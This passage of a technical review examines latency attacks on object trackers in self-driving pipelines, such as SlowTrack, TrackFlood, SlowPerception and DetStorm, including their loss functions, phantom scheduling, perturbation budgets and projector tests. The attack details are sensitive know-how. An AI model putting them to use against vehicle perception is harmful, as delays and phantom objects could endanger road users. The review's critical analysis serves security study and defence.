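*SlowTrack* is a white-box attack on the detector. Ma and colleagues say the attacker does not need to know the tracker's settings, but the algorithm that plans their attack takes *R* and *H* as inputs, so an attacker would at least have to guess them.

The attack divides the picture into regions, as in the example. In the first stage, the attacker creates tracks by making phantoms appear in one region for *H* consecutive frames, which gets them through probation, and then moves to a region where new phantoms won't overlap the existing tracks. In the second stage, the attacker returns to each region before *R* frames have passed and shows the phantoms there for one more frame. The division works because common trackers match objects largely by position, so phantoms match those from the previous visit to the same region but not those in other regions.

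The two stages overlap in time. At each step, the planning algorithm checks whether any region's tracks will expire within the next *H* frames. If so, it refreshes that region. Otherwise, it spends *H* frames starting a new one. Refreshing each filled region takes one frame per cycle, so eventually there is no gap of *H* frames left to start another. This limits the attack to *R* − *H* + 1 regions, or 55 with the settings that Jia and colleagues cite.

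To make the phantoms appear when the timetable calls for them, the attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise a sum of three losses. The first raises the scores of the candidate boxes in the chosen region:

score loss = average of max(*T* − *c*, *λ*)

Here *T* is the detector's confidence threshold, *c* is a candidate's score, and *λ* is a floor chosen by the attacker. With a floor of zero, the loss works like the first term in *Phantom Sponges*. A negative floor would keep raising the score past the threshold, which gives the phantom some margin.

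The second loss shrinks the boxes, for the same reason as in *Phantom Sponges*:

area loss = average of (box area ÷ picture area)²

Squaring makes large boxes count for much more than small ones. A box that covers 1% of the picture contributes 0.0001, and one twice as wide and twice as tall contributes 16 times as much. The attack leaves out this loss if the detector does not use NMS.

The third loss makes the phantoms match the tracks that the attacker wants to keep alive:

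matching loss = Ψ(*Tᵢ*, *F*′(*C*))

*Tᵢ* is the group of tracks in region *i*, *C* is the set of selected candidates, and *F*′ is the detector's filtering without its confidence threshold. Ψ is the distance the tracker uses to decide whether a box belongs to a track. Calculating Ψ for every pair takes a lot of computation, so in the first stage the attack instead applies the same perturbation to all the frames in which the same phantoms should appear, which puts the phantoms in roughly the same places. Reusing the same perturbation for longer makes the changes accumulate and weakens the attack, so Ma and colleagues switch to the matching loss for the second stage.

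The attacker multiplies each loss by a weight and adds a penalty for the L2 norm of the perturbation, to keep the changes faint. Unlike *Phantom Sponges*, this attack has no loss term to protect the detection of real objects.

Ma and colleagues removed one loss at a time to measure how much each contributes. They ran this ablation on SORT with a YOLOv5 detector, using an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and videos from MOT17, a pedestrian-tracking benchmark. The table gives increases relative to the clean run, so 1 means twice the clean value.

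| Version of the attack | Increase in tracks | Increase in tracking time | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 73.5 | 225.5 | 50.9 |
| Without matching loss | 66.9 | 171.4 | 38.3 |
| Without area loss | 63.9 | 153.2 | 34.0 |
| Without score loss | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attack needs the score loss, because without it there are no phantoms. The matching loss, which refreshes old tracks, matters less. Without it, the attack still achieved 91% of the growth in tracks and three quarters of the added delay. At least on this tracker, most of the damage seems to come from the flood of confident boxes.

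### A second per frame on desktop hardware

Ma and colleagues tested four pipelines: SORT with YOLOv5, FairMOT, ByteTrack and BoT-SORT. They used all 14 videos in MOT17 and ten randomly chosen videos from BDD, a large set of driving videos, and repeated the tests on three graphics cards. For comparison, they ran *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload*, which target only the detector, on the same pipelines.

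The results below are for MOT17 on the RTX 2080 Ti, in milliseconds per frame. The clean times are calculated from the attacked times and the reported increases, because the original table does not include them.

| Pipeline | Clean (calculated) | *Phantom Sponges* | *Overload* | *SlowTrack* | Reported increase for *SlowTrack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT with YOLOv5 | 21 | 199 | 411 | 1,082 | 50.9 |
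| FairMOT | 44 | 359 | 914 | 1,731 | 38.4 |
| ByteTrack | 59–67 | 188 | 427 | 621 | 9.5 |
| BoT-SORT | 156–158 | 2,460 | 3,195 | 4,101 | 25.3 |

*SlowTrack* caused the longest delay on every pipeline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Phantom Sponges*, which was designed as a single pattern for many frames. But *Overload*, like *SlowTrack*, computes a perturbation for each picture, and it added less than half as much delay on SORT.

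Ma and colleagues report each slowdown as the increase in running time divided by the clean time, so "50.9 times slowing down" means that the attacked run took 51.9 times as long as the clean one. The difference hardly matters for a slowdown this large, but the 1.8 reported for *Phantom Sponges* on ByteTrack means that the pipeline took 2.8 times as long. By the same convention, they describe 1,082 milliseconds as 1.6 times more than *Overload*'s 411, when it is 2.6 times as long.

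The increases also depend heavily on the speed of the clean pipeline. On the newer RTX 3090, SORT under attack took 1,018 milliseconds, only 6% less than on the 2080 Ti, but the reported increase was 25.7 instead of 50.9. The ratio halved because the clean pipeline took about 38 milliseconds on the newer card and 21 on the older one, but the attack was not much less harmful. The attacked times were probably similar because trackers of this kind usually run on the CPU. Bewley and colleagues timed SORT there, as Gu and colleagues did with the trackers in *TrackFlood*. Ma and colleagues list only graphics cards as their hardware, so the differences between their three set-ups may reflect the detector's speed more than the tracker's.

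Averaging the ratios makes the problem worse, because three of the 24 measurements for the tracking stage alone, all of them FairMOT on the driving videos, account for 60% of the total. The headline average increase for that stage is 453.8, but it falls to 210 without those three. For whole pipelines, the average increase is 28.4, and the individual increases vary much less.

Even without an attack, only one of the twelve combinations of pipeline and graphics card tested on MOT17 was fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second. That combination, SORT on the 2080 Ti, took less than 33 milliseconds per frame. Ma and colleagues used its delays in their crash simulations.

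The results held up over five repeated measurements, and changing the software's thresholds did not stop the attack. Raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the increase in tracks on SORT from 92.1 to 67.8. But *SlowTrack* does not list the value of *R* for each tracker and reports only that it used the suggested settings. The omission matters because SORT, as Bewley and colleagues published it, keeps a lost track for one frame, which would leave the attack hardly any old tracks to accumulate.

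These tests also used recorded videos, so the software could finish one frame before opening the next. A live camera delivers about 32 more frames during the 1,082 milliseconds that SORT spends on one. If the software drops them, it skips most of the frames in the attacker's schedule. Phantoms may then fail to appear in *H* consecutive processed frames, or return too late to keep their tracks from being deleted. If the software queues the frames instead, the schedule stays intact and the car falls further behind with every frame.

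### The same weakness on an embedded computer

In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues measured the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is closer to the hardware in a vehicle than a desktop graphics card is. They combined ByteTrack with the small detector YOLOX-S, allowed at most 500 boxes per frame and set *R* to 30. They ran 400 frames of one MOT17 video, discarded the first 100 so the pool had time to fill, and repeated this five times.

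The average number of tracks in the pool grew from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and the tracking stage slowed from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame. The whole pipeline took about 4.5 times as long as normal. If the tracker caused all of the added delay, the pipeline's time per frame rose from roughly 39 to 176 milliseconds. The 99th-percentile latency rose from 41.4 to 190.9 milliseconds. Because the clean pipeline already missed the usual 33-millisecond deadline, Gu and colleagues counted late frames against a 50-millisecond limit. Every attacked frame exceeded that limit, and no clean frame did.

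They then generated separate attacks for six more videos. On five of them the effect was as strong or stronger, with pools growing to 100 to 201 times their normal size and total times to around five times as long. On the remaining video, which had the most tracks to begin with, the pool grew only from 41.5 to 50.2 tracks and the total time rose by 6%. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector can therefore fail on a particular scene.

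The test used the code that Ma and colleagues released, but applied only the part of their attack that raises confidence, without the area loss or the matching loss. It also set no limit on the size of the perturbation and ran 220 iterations on each pair of frames. The results therefore show how much work phantoms can create for a tracker, but not whether a faint perturbation could create as much.

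The delay was also much shorter on the Jetson than on the desktop, which is surprising for a smaller computer. ByteTrack's total time rose by more than 550 milliseconds on the 2080 Ti, about four times the increase on the Jetson. The clean tracker seems to have taken 3 to 4 milliseconds on both machines, and the relative growth in tracks was similar when averaged over several videos. The missing losses may explain part of the gap, but in the ablation on SORT, removing either one alone cut the delay by no more than a third. The rest of the gap remains unexplained, which is a good reason not to apply a delay in milliseconds measured on one set-up to another car.

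Even so, 137 milliseconds is a serious delay, about four frames at 30 frames a second. It is far more than the few milliseconds that attacks on NMS added to recent detectors on a desktop card. The total also exceeds the EVADE study's strictest limit of 100 milliseconds, though not its most lenient limit of 500. The second premise of the crash claim, that added work causes real delay on a car's hardware, is therefore better supported for trackers than for NMS.

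Re-identification can make a tracker even slower under attack. BoT-SORT can use this technique, in which a neural network describes the appearance of every detected object so that the tracker can recognise it later. Gu and colleagues tested a version of BoT-SORT with re-identification against the attack they had made for ByteTrack, without adapting it. The average tracking time rose from 109 milliseconds to 26.65 seconds per frame. When they limited the matching work, tracking still took almost 11 seconds, nearly all of it spent on re-identification, because the network had to process each phantom object separately. The test was a single run with a confidence threshold of 0.001, which lets through far more false detections than a normal threshold of 0.25. The transfer from one tracker to another is probably the more useful result, because an attacker who can fool the detector may not need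 to know much about the tracker.

### Late and wrong at the same time

Gu and colleagues also checked what the tracker reported under attack, using a standard score called multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA). It counts three kinds of error, namely objects the tracker missed, false objects it reported, and switches of identity between objects:

MOTA = 1 − (missed + false + switches) ÷ real objects

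The video contained 12,075 real objects, with each one counted again in every frame. On clean images the tracker missed 3,860 of them, reported 1,175 false ones and switched identities 89 times, for a MOTA of 57.57%. Under attack it missed 8,263, reported 189,508 false ones and switched identities 752 times. Because the errors far outnumber the real objects, MOTA falls to −1,544%.

The survey by Gu and colleagues gives different numbers for this test, with MOTA falling from 57.19 to 1.08. Gu and colleagues may have confused MOTA with IDF1, which measures how consistently a tracker keeps the same identity on the same object. *TrackShield* reports that IDF1 fell from 56.83 to 1.12, close to the survey's lower value. The error counts in *TrackShield* give a MOTA of −1,544%, so that value is safer to use.

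Over 400 frames, the errors average about 474 false objects per frame in a scene with 30 real ones. The tracker also found only 32% of the real objects, down from 68%. One plausible reason is that the detector keeps only its highest-scoring boxes, so false boxes with high scores displace the boxes around real people.

These counts may overstate the damage from a more restrained attack. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from latency, using the lower confidence threshold and a perturbation with no size limit. Ma and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their paper doesn't show how many real objects their fainter perturbations would have hidden.

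Still, this method seems unable to keep the tracker busy for long without also passing some phantoms to the rest of the car. Phantoms have to pass the detector's filters to reach the tracker, and they have to match their tracks from time to time or the tracker will delete those tracks. ByteTrack doesn't report a track while it is lost, which would hide most of a pool of 1,678, but it reports the track again when the phantom reappears.

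*SlowTrack* is therefore not a pure timing attack, even though its purpose is delay. A monitor could detect it without measuring latency, because the number of tracks jumps from 20 to more than 1,600. A delay of a full second, as on SORT, could plausibly cause an accident on its own. When the delay is 137 milliseconds and every frame contains hundreds of false objects, the wrong object list may well be more dangerous than the delay.

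## How much the image must change

Researchers usually describe their latency attacks as imperceptible. In *TrackFlood*, the most thorough test of this on embedded hardware, patterns faint enough to fit that description added only a few milliseconds per frame. Missed deadlines became common only when the attacker could change each pixel two to four times as much. *SlowTrack* reports delays of a second from changes that look just as small, but it measured the changes differently and computed them for each video, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

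### Who might notice

*Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) requires the attacker to keep every change within a fixed distance of the original picture so that nobody notices the attack. Both this paper and *TrackFlood*, by Gu and colleagues, use a norm as a substitute for a human viewer. Gu and colleagues call a limit of 8/255 imperceptible and amplify the pattern tenfold to make it visible in a figure, but they report no test with viewers. A norm also ignores how the changes are arranged. Brightening a clear sky by eight levels makes it slightly paler, while alternating the same eight levels in a regular grid might leave a visible texture.

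A driverless car may have nobody looking at its camera frames. Stealth matters more if a safety driver or remote operator watches a screen, or if an investigator reviews the recordings after a crash. These people would probably see the detector's boxes as well as the picture. In one example from *TrackFlood*, a perturbation of 8/255 raised the number of boxes on a street scene from 7 to 40, and the phantom objects included chairs, umbrellas and a dining table.

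Software can also check the output for signs of an attack. Real objects tend to match their tracks from one frame to the next, whereas a high number of boxes may only mean a busy junction. In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues therefore measured the shares of tracks and detections that had a match. On normal video, the medians were 0.70 for tracks and 0.55 for detections. Under a *SlowTrack*-style attack they fell to 0.52 and 0.25, even though such an attack deliberately matches some phantoms to old tracks. That attack had no limit on its perturbation, so a fainter one might be harder to detect.

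A few extra boxes could also pass for normal traffic. With the detector YOLO26, one fixed pattern at 8/255 raised the average from 6.0 to 9.1 boxes per frame, but it made the pipeline only 11% slower.

### An average L2 and an L∞ limit

Ma and colleagues report an average L2 norm of about 0.021 for *SlowTrack*. If this were a plain L2 norm on images with brightness from 0 to 1, the attacker could change only one colour value of one pixel, by about five levels out of 255. That is implausibly small, so they must have divided the norm by something related to the size of the image, but they don't say what.

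The 0.021 could plausibly be the root mean square, the typical change per colour value. That would be about 5.4 levels, less than the 8 that *TrackFlood* allows. Even then, an average doesn't show where the changes are. In a picture 640 pixels square, the root mean square would be 0.021 if every value changed by 5.4 levels, or if a black square about 13 pixels wide turned completely white and the rest of the picture stayed the same. Only the first change is within an L∞ limit of 8/255.

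The L∞ limit also caps the change in every frame, whereas Ma and colleagues only penalise large changes. Their 0.021 is an average, so some frames may have changed much more.

One attack can change the image less than another and still cause a longer delay. On driving videos with the SORT tracker and an RTX 2080 Ti, Ma and colleagues measured an average L2 norm of 0.042 for *Phantom Sponges* and 0.010 for *SlowTrack*. *SlowTrack* increased the total time by 49.4 times the clean time, about four times the increase from *Phantom Sponges* (11.7 times). To measure how much a more visible change adds to the delay, researchers have to vary how much a single attack may change the image and keep everything else the same.

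### Detectors without NMS

*TrackFlood* does this for three detectors that don't use NMS. Two of them, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, learn to give a high score to only one box per object. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, both always score 8,400 candidate boxes.

RT-DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to produce exactly 300 predictions per picture. During training, the Hungarian algorithm pairs each real object with one prediction. The algorithm can be slow, but an attacker can't exploit that on the road. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the detector skips this step there because it has no correct answers to match its predictions against.

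All three detectors therefore do the same calculations whatever the picture contains, so their running time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal. According to Gu and colleagues, *Can't Slow me Down* also found that detectors in RT-DETR's family don't slow down when there are more objects. Variants that skip parts of the picture to save time might be vulnerable, but the survey lists this only as a conjecture.

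An attacker can still push more of their predictions above the confidence threshold to load the tracker.

### Flood and spread

*TrackFlood* needs to know how changing each pixel would affect the number of boxes above the threshold. The normal software interface hides the information needed for this calculation, so Gu and colleagues modified it to recover the raw scores. A plain count is no use for the search either, because it doesn't change at all until a box crosses the threshold. They replaced it with a smooth approximation:

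flood = sum of *σ*(50 × (*c* − 0.25))

Here *c* is a candidate's score, 0.25 is the threshold, and *σ* is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A candidate that scores 0.24 counts as 0.38 of a box, one that scores 0.26 counts as 0.62, and one that scores 0.90 counts as a full box. Four candidates that score 0.05, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.90 have a flood value of 2.0. If the attacker raises the scores to 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.92, the flood value rises to 3.9, close to the four candidates that are now above the threshold.

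The second term, spread, is the sum of the variances of the boxes' horizontal and vertical positions. It rewards phantoms that are far apart, because four separate boxes create four tracks for the tracker to update, while four boxes almost on top of each other may end up as one.

The attack maximises flood + 0.1 × spread. Positions run from 0 to 1 across the picture, so their variance in each direction can't exceed 0.25, and the spread term can add at most 0.05. Each extra box adds about 1 to the flood term. The spread term therefore probably contributes little, though it can still affect how the attack changes pixels that barely influence the count. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the attack without it.

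RT-DETR needed a different flood term because the smooth count barely changes with the scores of candidates far below the threshold, which gives the search little guidance on how to raise them. The replacement penalises every prediction by the amount its score falls short of 0.55, so it pushes a score of 0.05 upward as strongly as one of 0.24.

The search changes each pixel by up to two levels per step. It leaves alone the grey bars that the software adds to make a picture square, because an attacker at the camera couldn't change them.

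For the main tests, Gu and colleagues trained one universal perturbation for each combination of detector and budget, using frames from KITTI, a set of recorded drives. They then applied each perturbation unchanged to 593 other KITTI frames.

### The budget sweep

They timed the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255. The table gives the median combined time for the detector and tracker as a multiple of the clean time and, in brackets, the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. The OC-SORT tracker matches objects by their motion alone.

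| Detector | Tracker | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.02 (0%) | 1.47 (0%) | 2.59 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 1.00 (0%) | 2.11 (0%) | 4.37 (17%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.01 (0%) | 1.18 (0%) | 3.08 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.01 (0%) | 1.37 (0%) | 5.17 (69%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.00 (0%) | 1.09 (0%) | 1.41 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
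| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.01 (0%) | 1.11 (0%) | 1.51 (14%) | 2.19 (78%) |

At 4/255 the attack barely works. At 8/255 it slows every pipeline in the table but causes no missed deadlines. At 16/255, YOLO26 missed 69% of its deadlines with OC-SORT and 77% with DeepOCSORT, a related tracker that also compares objects' appearance. These measurements don't quite support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that catastrophic deadline failures occur only at 32/255.

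These pipelines are so fast that a large slowdown factor can add little time. The tracker's separate timings suggest that YOLOv10 with ByteTrack takes about 5.6 milliseconds on a clean frame, so a factor of 1.47 adds less than 3 milliseconds. The pipeline would have to run almost six times as long to miss a 33-millisecond deadline. RT-DETR with ByteTrack takes about 17 milliseconds, so doubling its time is enough. That is why RT-DETR missed a quarter of its deadlines at a factor of 1.90, while YOLO26 missed none at a factor of 3.10.

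The tests at 8/255 therefore produced no missed deadlines partly because the deadlines left a lot of spare time. Both YOLO detectors were the smallest versions available, and the timings leave out preprocessing and the decoding of the detector's output. A car with a larger detector, or one that runs other software on the same computer, could have less time to spare.

A stronger pattern doesn't always produce many more phantoms. When the pattern's strength doubled from 16/255 to 32/255, the average number of boxes per frame rose from 65 to 238 for YOLOv10. For YOLO26 it rose only from 88 to 98, which explains why that model's slowdown levelled off.

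Random noise did not have this effect in a small comparison on six frames. Clean frames averaged 7.5 boxes, compared with 7.3 and 7.7 for two kinds of noise at 8/255 and 10.5 for the optimised pattern. The slowdown therefore seems to come from the design of the pattern, although six frames are too few to be sure.

### Crowded scenes and slower trackers

With the same limit on pixel changes, an attack slows the tracker more in a crowded scene. Gu and colleagues tested the universal attack at 8/255 on four complete KITTI clips. On the most crowded clip, the tracker took 1.94 to 3.54 times as long, depending on the detector. On a sparse one, it took 1.06 to 1.69 times as long. Busy streets are also where a car most needs an up-to-date list of objects.

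No detector was safest everywhere. RT-DETR's limit of 300 predictions made it hard to flood on quiet roads. On cluttered roads, though, it reported about 25 objects per frame, compared with about 6 for the YOLO detectors, which gave the attack more detections to add to. In one test on the 593 frames, the attack raised RT-DETR's average from 22.8 to 65.4 objects per frame.

That test also shows how much the results vary. When Gu and colleagues trained another pattern for RT-DETR at the same nominal budget, the average was only 36.8 boxes. The end-to-end slowdown with ByteTrack was 1.22 times for the first pattern and 1.09 times for the second. The budget sweep uses one pattern for each detector and budget, so small differences between its results may be due to chance in training.

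The choice of tracker matters as much as the choice of detector. With YOLOv10 at 8/255, ByteTrack's own running time doubled, while OC-SORT's nearly tripled, from 3.8 to 11.1 milliseconds. BoT-SORT took 3.08 times as long without motion compensation, but only 1.23 times as long with that stage's fixed running time included.

Four clips are too few for strong statistical conclusions. If the attack had no effect and each clip were equally likely to come out faster or slower, all four would be slower one time in sixteen, which is above the usual one-in-twenty cutoff for statistical significance. Gu and colleagues also tested their patterns on only one dataset, and in the EVADE tests, the universal patterns of two older attacks failed when moved from one set of driving scenes to another.

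The results could overstate the attack's effect in a car, because a driving system could discard chairs and dining tables before they reach the tracker, leaving it fewer objects to process. The team didn't test an attack restricted to objects that belong on a road. The sequential timings could also understate the slowdown in a pipelined system whose slowest stage is the tracker.

### Other evidence on the trade

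Shapira and colleagues also tested *Phantom Sponges* with different L2 limits on the perturbation. As the limit rose, more boxes reached NMS, until the number was close to the detector's maximum. On driving images, raising the limit from 30 to 70 increased NMS time from 13 to 37.1 milliseconds and reduced the share of original objects the detector still found from 77% to 18%. They warn that a larger perturbation is also easier to see.

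The budget explains only part of that difference, because the second version also dropped the protection of real objects. In a 640 × 640 pixel image, an L2 limit of 70 allows every pixel value to change by 16 levels, and a limit of 30 allows about 7, although in both cases the attacker may concentrate the change in a few places. The smaller limit is therefore roughly comparable in total size to 8/255, and the larger one to 16/255.

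*Can't Slow me Down* makes a cleaner comparison by testing L2 limits from 10 to 70 under the same attack, but it measures the detector's accuracy instead of delay. An undefended detector scored 72.1 at a limit of 10, 64.2 at 30, 32.9 at 50 and 7.5 at 70. As in *TrackFlood*, most of the damage came at the larger limits.

*SlowTrack* is the main exception. If its L2 values are root mean squares, it delayed SORT by a second with smaller changes than *TrackFlood* used to add a few milliseconds. This could be because Ma and colleagues computed their perturbations for each video instead of using one fixed pattern, and timed the phantoms so that lost tracks would pile up.

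A fixed pattern probably puts many of its phantoms in the same places in every frame, so the tracker can match them to existing tracks. In one *TrackFlood* example, the number of active tracks rose from about 4 to between 10 and 17 and stayed there. The *SlowTrack*-style attack on the same model of computer produced more than 1,600 tracks, but with no limit on the perturbation. Gu and colleagues didn't test a version of *SlowTrack* within their own limits, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the timing of the phantoms and how much from the detectors, videos and hardware.

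The evidence suggests that a fixed pattern, which an attacker could apply to live video, causes only a small delay if it is faint and must be much stronger to cause a long one. Perturbations computed frame by frame may cause far more delay at the same strength, but they are also much harder to use on a moving car. Gu and colleagues complain in their survey that papers on latency attacks often leave the perturbation budget unstated or define it inconsistently, which makes it hard to combine the papers' results into a single curve.

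### Why a small norm says little about the street

A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change nearly every pixel, including the sky, by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. This limit makes the attack fainter but no easier to deliver. Changing an image file this way is easy, but outdoors the attacker would have to control the light reaching the whole lens to within a few levels while the car moves.

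Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the picture between the camera and the detector, for example by compromising the camera's driver software or image processor. They also mention injecting light into the sensor from a distance, but didn't test it. Someone who controls the driver software could just hold back the frames, so they may not need a latency attack. A subtle pattern would mainly help if the car checked when frames arrived but not what they contained.

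A printed poster, by contrast, can change a small part of the picture by a hundred levels or more, which exceeds any strict L∞ limit. But anyone with a printer can make one, and passers-by might take it for an advertisement. Ma and colleagues tried such a patch in a preliminary digital test on SORT. It increased the total time by 82.3 times the clean time, compared with 50.9 times for the faint version. They attribute the larger increase to the patch's much stronger perturbation, which gave them better control over where the phantoms appeared.

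The patch result doesn't show that *SlowTrack* works outdoors, which Ma and colleagues say is still unclear. *SlowPerception* (2024), a paper on projector attacks, points out that an attacker can create far fewer phantoms in the physical world than in an image file. Dividing the picture into regions, as *SlowTrack* does, reduces the number further. If a projected pattern can produce 300 phantoms and the attacker divides it into three regions, only 100 are available for each frame.

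## Reaching the camera with projected light and printed patches

An attacker outside the car can change only the scene in front of the camera, not the image file, for instance by projecting a pattern onto a wall or holding up a poster. Printed patches have shown little sign of working physically, but two teams report large delays with projectors. On an RTX 2080 Ti running YOLOv5 and the SORT tracker, one team measured an average of about 1.5 seconds per frame and the other about 1.8. Both teams knew exactly which detector they were attacking and processed recorded video instead of a live feed.

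### From a pattern to pixels

A digital attack can raise or lower any colour value of any pixel by an exact amount, but a projector can only add light. The wall it shines on also changes the pattern, because red brick reflects little green light and rough plaster breaks up fine detail. The viewing angle stretches the pattern and movement blurs it. The camera may also shorten its exposure in response to the extra light, which darkens the rest of the picture. The software then shrinks the frame. If the camera records 1,920 pixels across and the detector accepts 640, three neighbouring pixels blend into one, and a pattern that depends on the differences between them can disappear.

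Ambient light matters even more. A projector that adds 100 lux (a unit of illumination) to a wall doubles the wall's brightness if the ambient light is also 100 lux. In daylight of 10,000 lux, the same projector increases the brightness by only 1%.

An attacker with a projector can't change every part of the camera's image, since nobody can project onto the sky. The attacker also doesn't know when the camera will capture its next frame, so they can't match a pattern to a specific frame as they could in a digital attack.

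Attackers try to compensate with a technique called expectation over transformation. They apply random changes in brightness, colour, angle and blur while optimising the pattern, to find one that works well on average. *SlowPerception* adds a small neural network that predicts how each projected colour will look on a given surface.

### Printed patches

Muller and colleagues describe a Daedalus poster 21.5 cm square, placed within 1.8 metres of the camera. Each poster took 22 to 39 minutes to compute and worked only for the scene it was made for. The longest delay was 0.03 seconds, which according to *SlowPerception* is no longer than the detector normally takes. Muller and colleagues add that an attacker who can cover so much of the view could simply block the camera.

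The patch version of *SlowTrack* did far better, but only in a preliminary test on recorded pedestrian videos. Ma and colleagues left the patch's size and position for later work, although these largely determine whether anyone could use it on a street.

Printed patterns can still fool a detector when a real camera films them. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a camera in an approaching car filmed a pedestrian wearing a sheet of A4 paper. The detector found the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was blank, but missed them completely when it had the patch printed on it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes many similar attacks, some of which use lasers or projectors to hide objects from driver-assistance systems.

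These attacks only have to make an object disappear, whereas a latency attack has to create hundreds of phantom objects. In the usual type of detector, a pattern affects only the area it covers and the area just around it, so a sheet of A4 paper a few metres from the camera has little room for that many phantoms.

### SlowPerception: the same wall, different shapes

*SlowPerception* has the same two lead authors as *SlowTrack* and also fills the tracker with lost tracks. *SlowTrack* puts new phantoms in a different region of the picture so that they don't match old tracks, which leaves most of the available surface unused at any moment. *SlowPerception* uses the whole surface every time and prevents matches by changing the shape of the boxes.

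One pattern produces wide, flat boxes and another produces tall, narrow ones. A box 40 pixels wide and 10 high shares only 100 pixels with a box 10 wide and 40 high at the same spot, out of 700 that they cover together. Their IoU is 0.14, so a tracker that matches by overlap is likely to treat the second box as a new object. To get these shapes, the attacker adds a third loss to the usual ones for score and area:

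shape loss = average of (width ÷ height − target)²

With a target of 4, the flat box contributes nothing and a square one contributes 9. Each pattern has its own target.

If a wall has room for 300 phantoms, three patterns can create 900 tracks, with 300 boxes in each frame. *SlowTrack* with three regions would create 300 tracks, with 100 boxes in each frame. The paper estimates the tracker's work as the number of boxes times the square of the number of tracks, so it puts the new method's load at 27 times that of *SlowTrack*.

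This advantage did not show up in a digital test. When the team kept its own losses but scheduled the phantoms as *SlowTrack* does, the delay fell only from 3.20 to 3.10 seconds. An attacker can easily add many phantoms to an image file, so needing fewer may matter more on a real wall, but the team didn't repeat the comparison there. The team's own schedule did reduce the average number of tracks the tracker reported, from 13.2 to 3.9. A car under this attack might therefore have fewer phantoms to brake for.

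The team ran the physical test in a car park at their institution, using a projector that cost about $500. They filmed a U-turn and a left turn from the viewpoint of a moving car, with about twice as much ambient light for the left turn. They don't state the distances or the absolute light levels. The projector looped the patterns, and the team didn't try to synchronise them with the camera.

The team then ran the videos through YOLOv5 and three trackers on three desktop computers, with a Titan V, an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 3090. For comparison, they adapted *Phantom Sponges* and *SlowTrack* to the projector. The table gives seconds per frame, averaged here over the three computers. The clean and digital columns come from recorded driving datasets, so the scenes differ from those in the car park.

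| Tracker | Clean, dataset | *Phantom Sponges*, projected | *SlowTrack*, projected | *SlowPerception*, projected | *SlowPerception*, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.48 | 3.30 |
| OC-SORT | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 4.09 |
| BoostTrack+ | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 4.69 | 17.38 |

The reported average is 2.5 seconds, although the 18 published values for the projected attack average 2.4 and range from 0.8 to 5.7. BoostTrack+ raises the average because it applies re-identification to every box. The other two trackers average 1.2 seconds.

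The projected attack produced 71% as many tracks as the digital one but only 30% of the delay. If the computation grows faster than the number of tracks, losing a few phantoms to poor light or an awkward angle greatly reduces the delay.

The projected version of *SlowTrack* is the closest thing to a physical test of that attack, and it largely failed on SORT. Latency was about 0.1 seconds per frame, compared with about a second in Ma and colleagues' digital tests. The projected version is a somewhat unfair baseline, because *SlowTrack* wasn't built for a projector and the people who adapted it had a newer attack to promote, even if some of them had also designed *SlowTrack*.

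The long delays may also be partly due to the tracking software. In the *TrackShield* tests, ByteTrack took 0.14 seconds per frame on a small Jetson computer with about 1,700 tracks. SORT took 1.4 seconds on a desktop with about 1,800 tracks. The comparison is rough because the two attacks differ, but the tenfold gap suggests that a well-written tracker could remove much of the delay without any special defence.

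### DetStorm: patterns that follow the scene

Muller and colleagues filmed their attack from a real autonomous vehicle. They had found that a supposedly universal pattern from *Phantom Sponges* depended on its training images. A pattern trained on dark scenes created phantoms only on dark surfaces such as roads and shadows. They also rejected *Overload*, because it needs about three minutes to compute each image, and *SlowTrack*, because it changes the whole picture, including the sky, and needs new calculations for nearly every frame.

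The DetStorm attack projects patterns prepared in advance for 119 kinds of surface, including roads, walls, cars and signs. During the attack, a second camera films the scene, a neural network labels the surfaces, and software combines the matching patterns into one picture for the projector. A laptop could update this picture about 29 times a second, so the attack could follow changes in the scene without optimising new patterns.

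Each prepared pattern minimises a weighted sum:

total = *λ*₁ × (shortfall in score) + *λ*₂ × (distance between boxes + largest overlap) ÷ 3

The distance term has two parts, the L1 and L2 distances between the boxes' centres, which is why the sum is divided by three. These parts are meant to defeat Confluence and DIoU, two alternative versions of NMS that identify duplicates by distance. This design is puzzling because, by the paper's description, these versions delete boxes that are close together, yet the attack pulls boxes closer. Muller and colleagues nevertheless report that every phantom survived both versions, compared with 68% and 79% for *Phantom Sponges*.

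The paper's best-known figure, an average increase of 506% in detected objects, comes from a simulation. The team took 1,000 examples from a driving dataset and digitally added the patterns, but only to surfaces that a projector could reach. *Phantom Sponges*, restricted to the same surfaces, produced an increase of 487%, but DetStorm's average slowdown was 1.6 to 4.8 times as large, depending on the hardware.

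The 8.1-second delay comes from the physical experiments. The team ran 34 attacks in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daytime, with permission from the local police. A human drove the vehicle while its camera recorded the projected patterns. The team later replayed the recordings on five types of graphics processor, including the RTX 2080 Ti installed in the vehicle. All times in the table are in seconds.

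| Hardware | Clean average | Longest in simulation | Average with projector | Longest with projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
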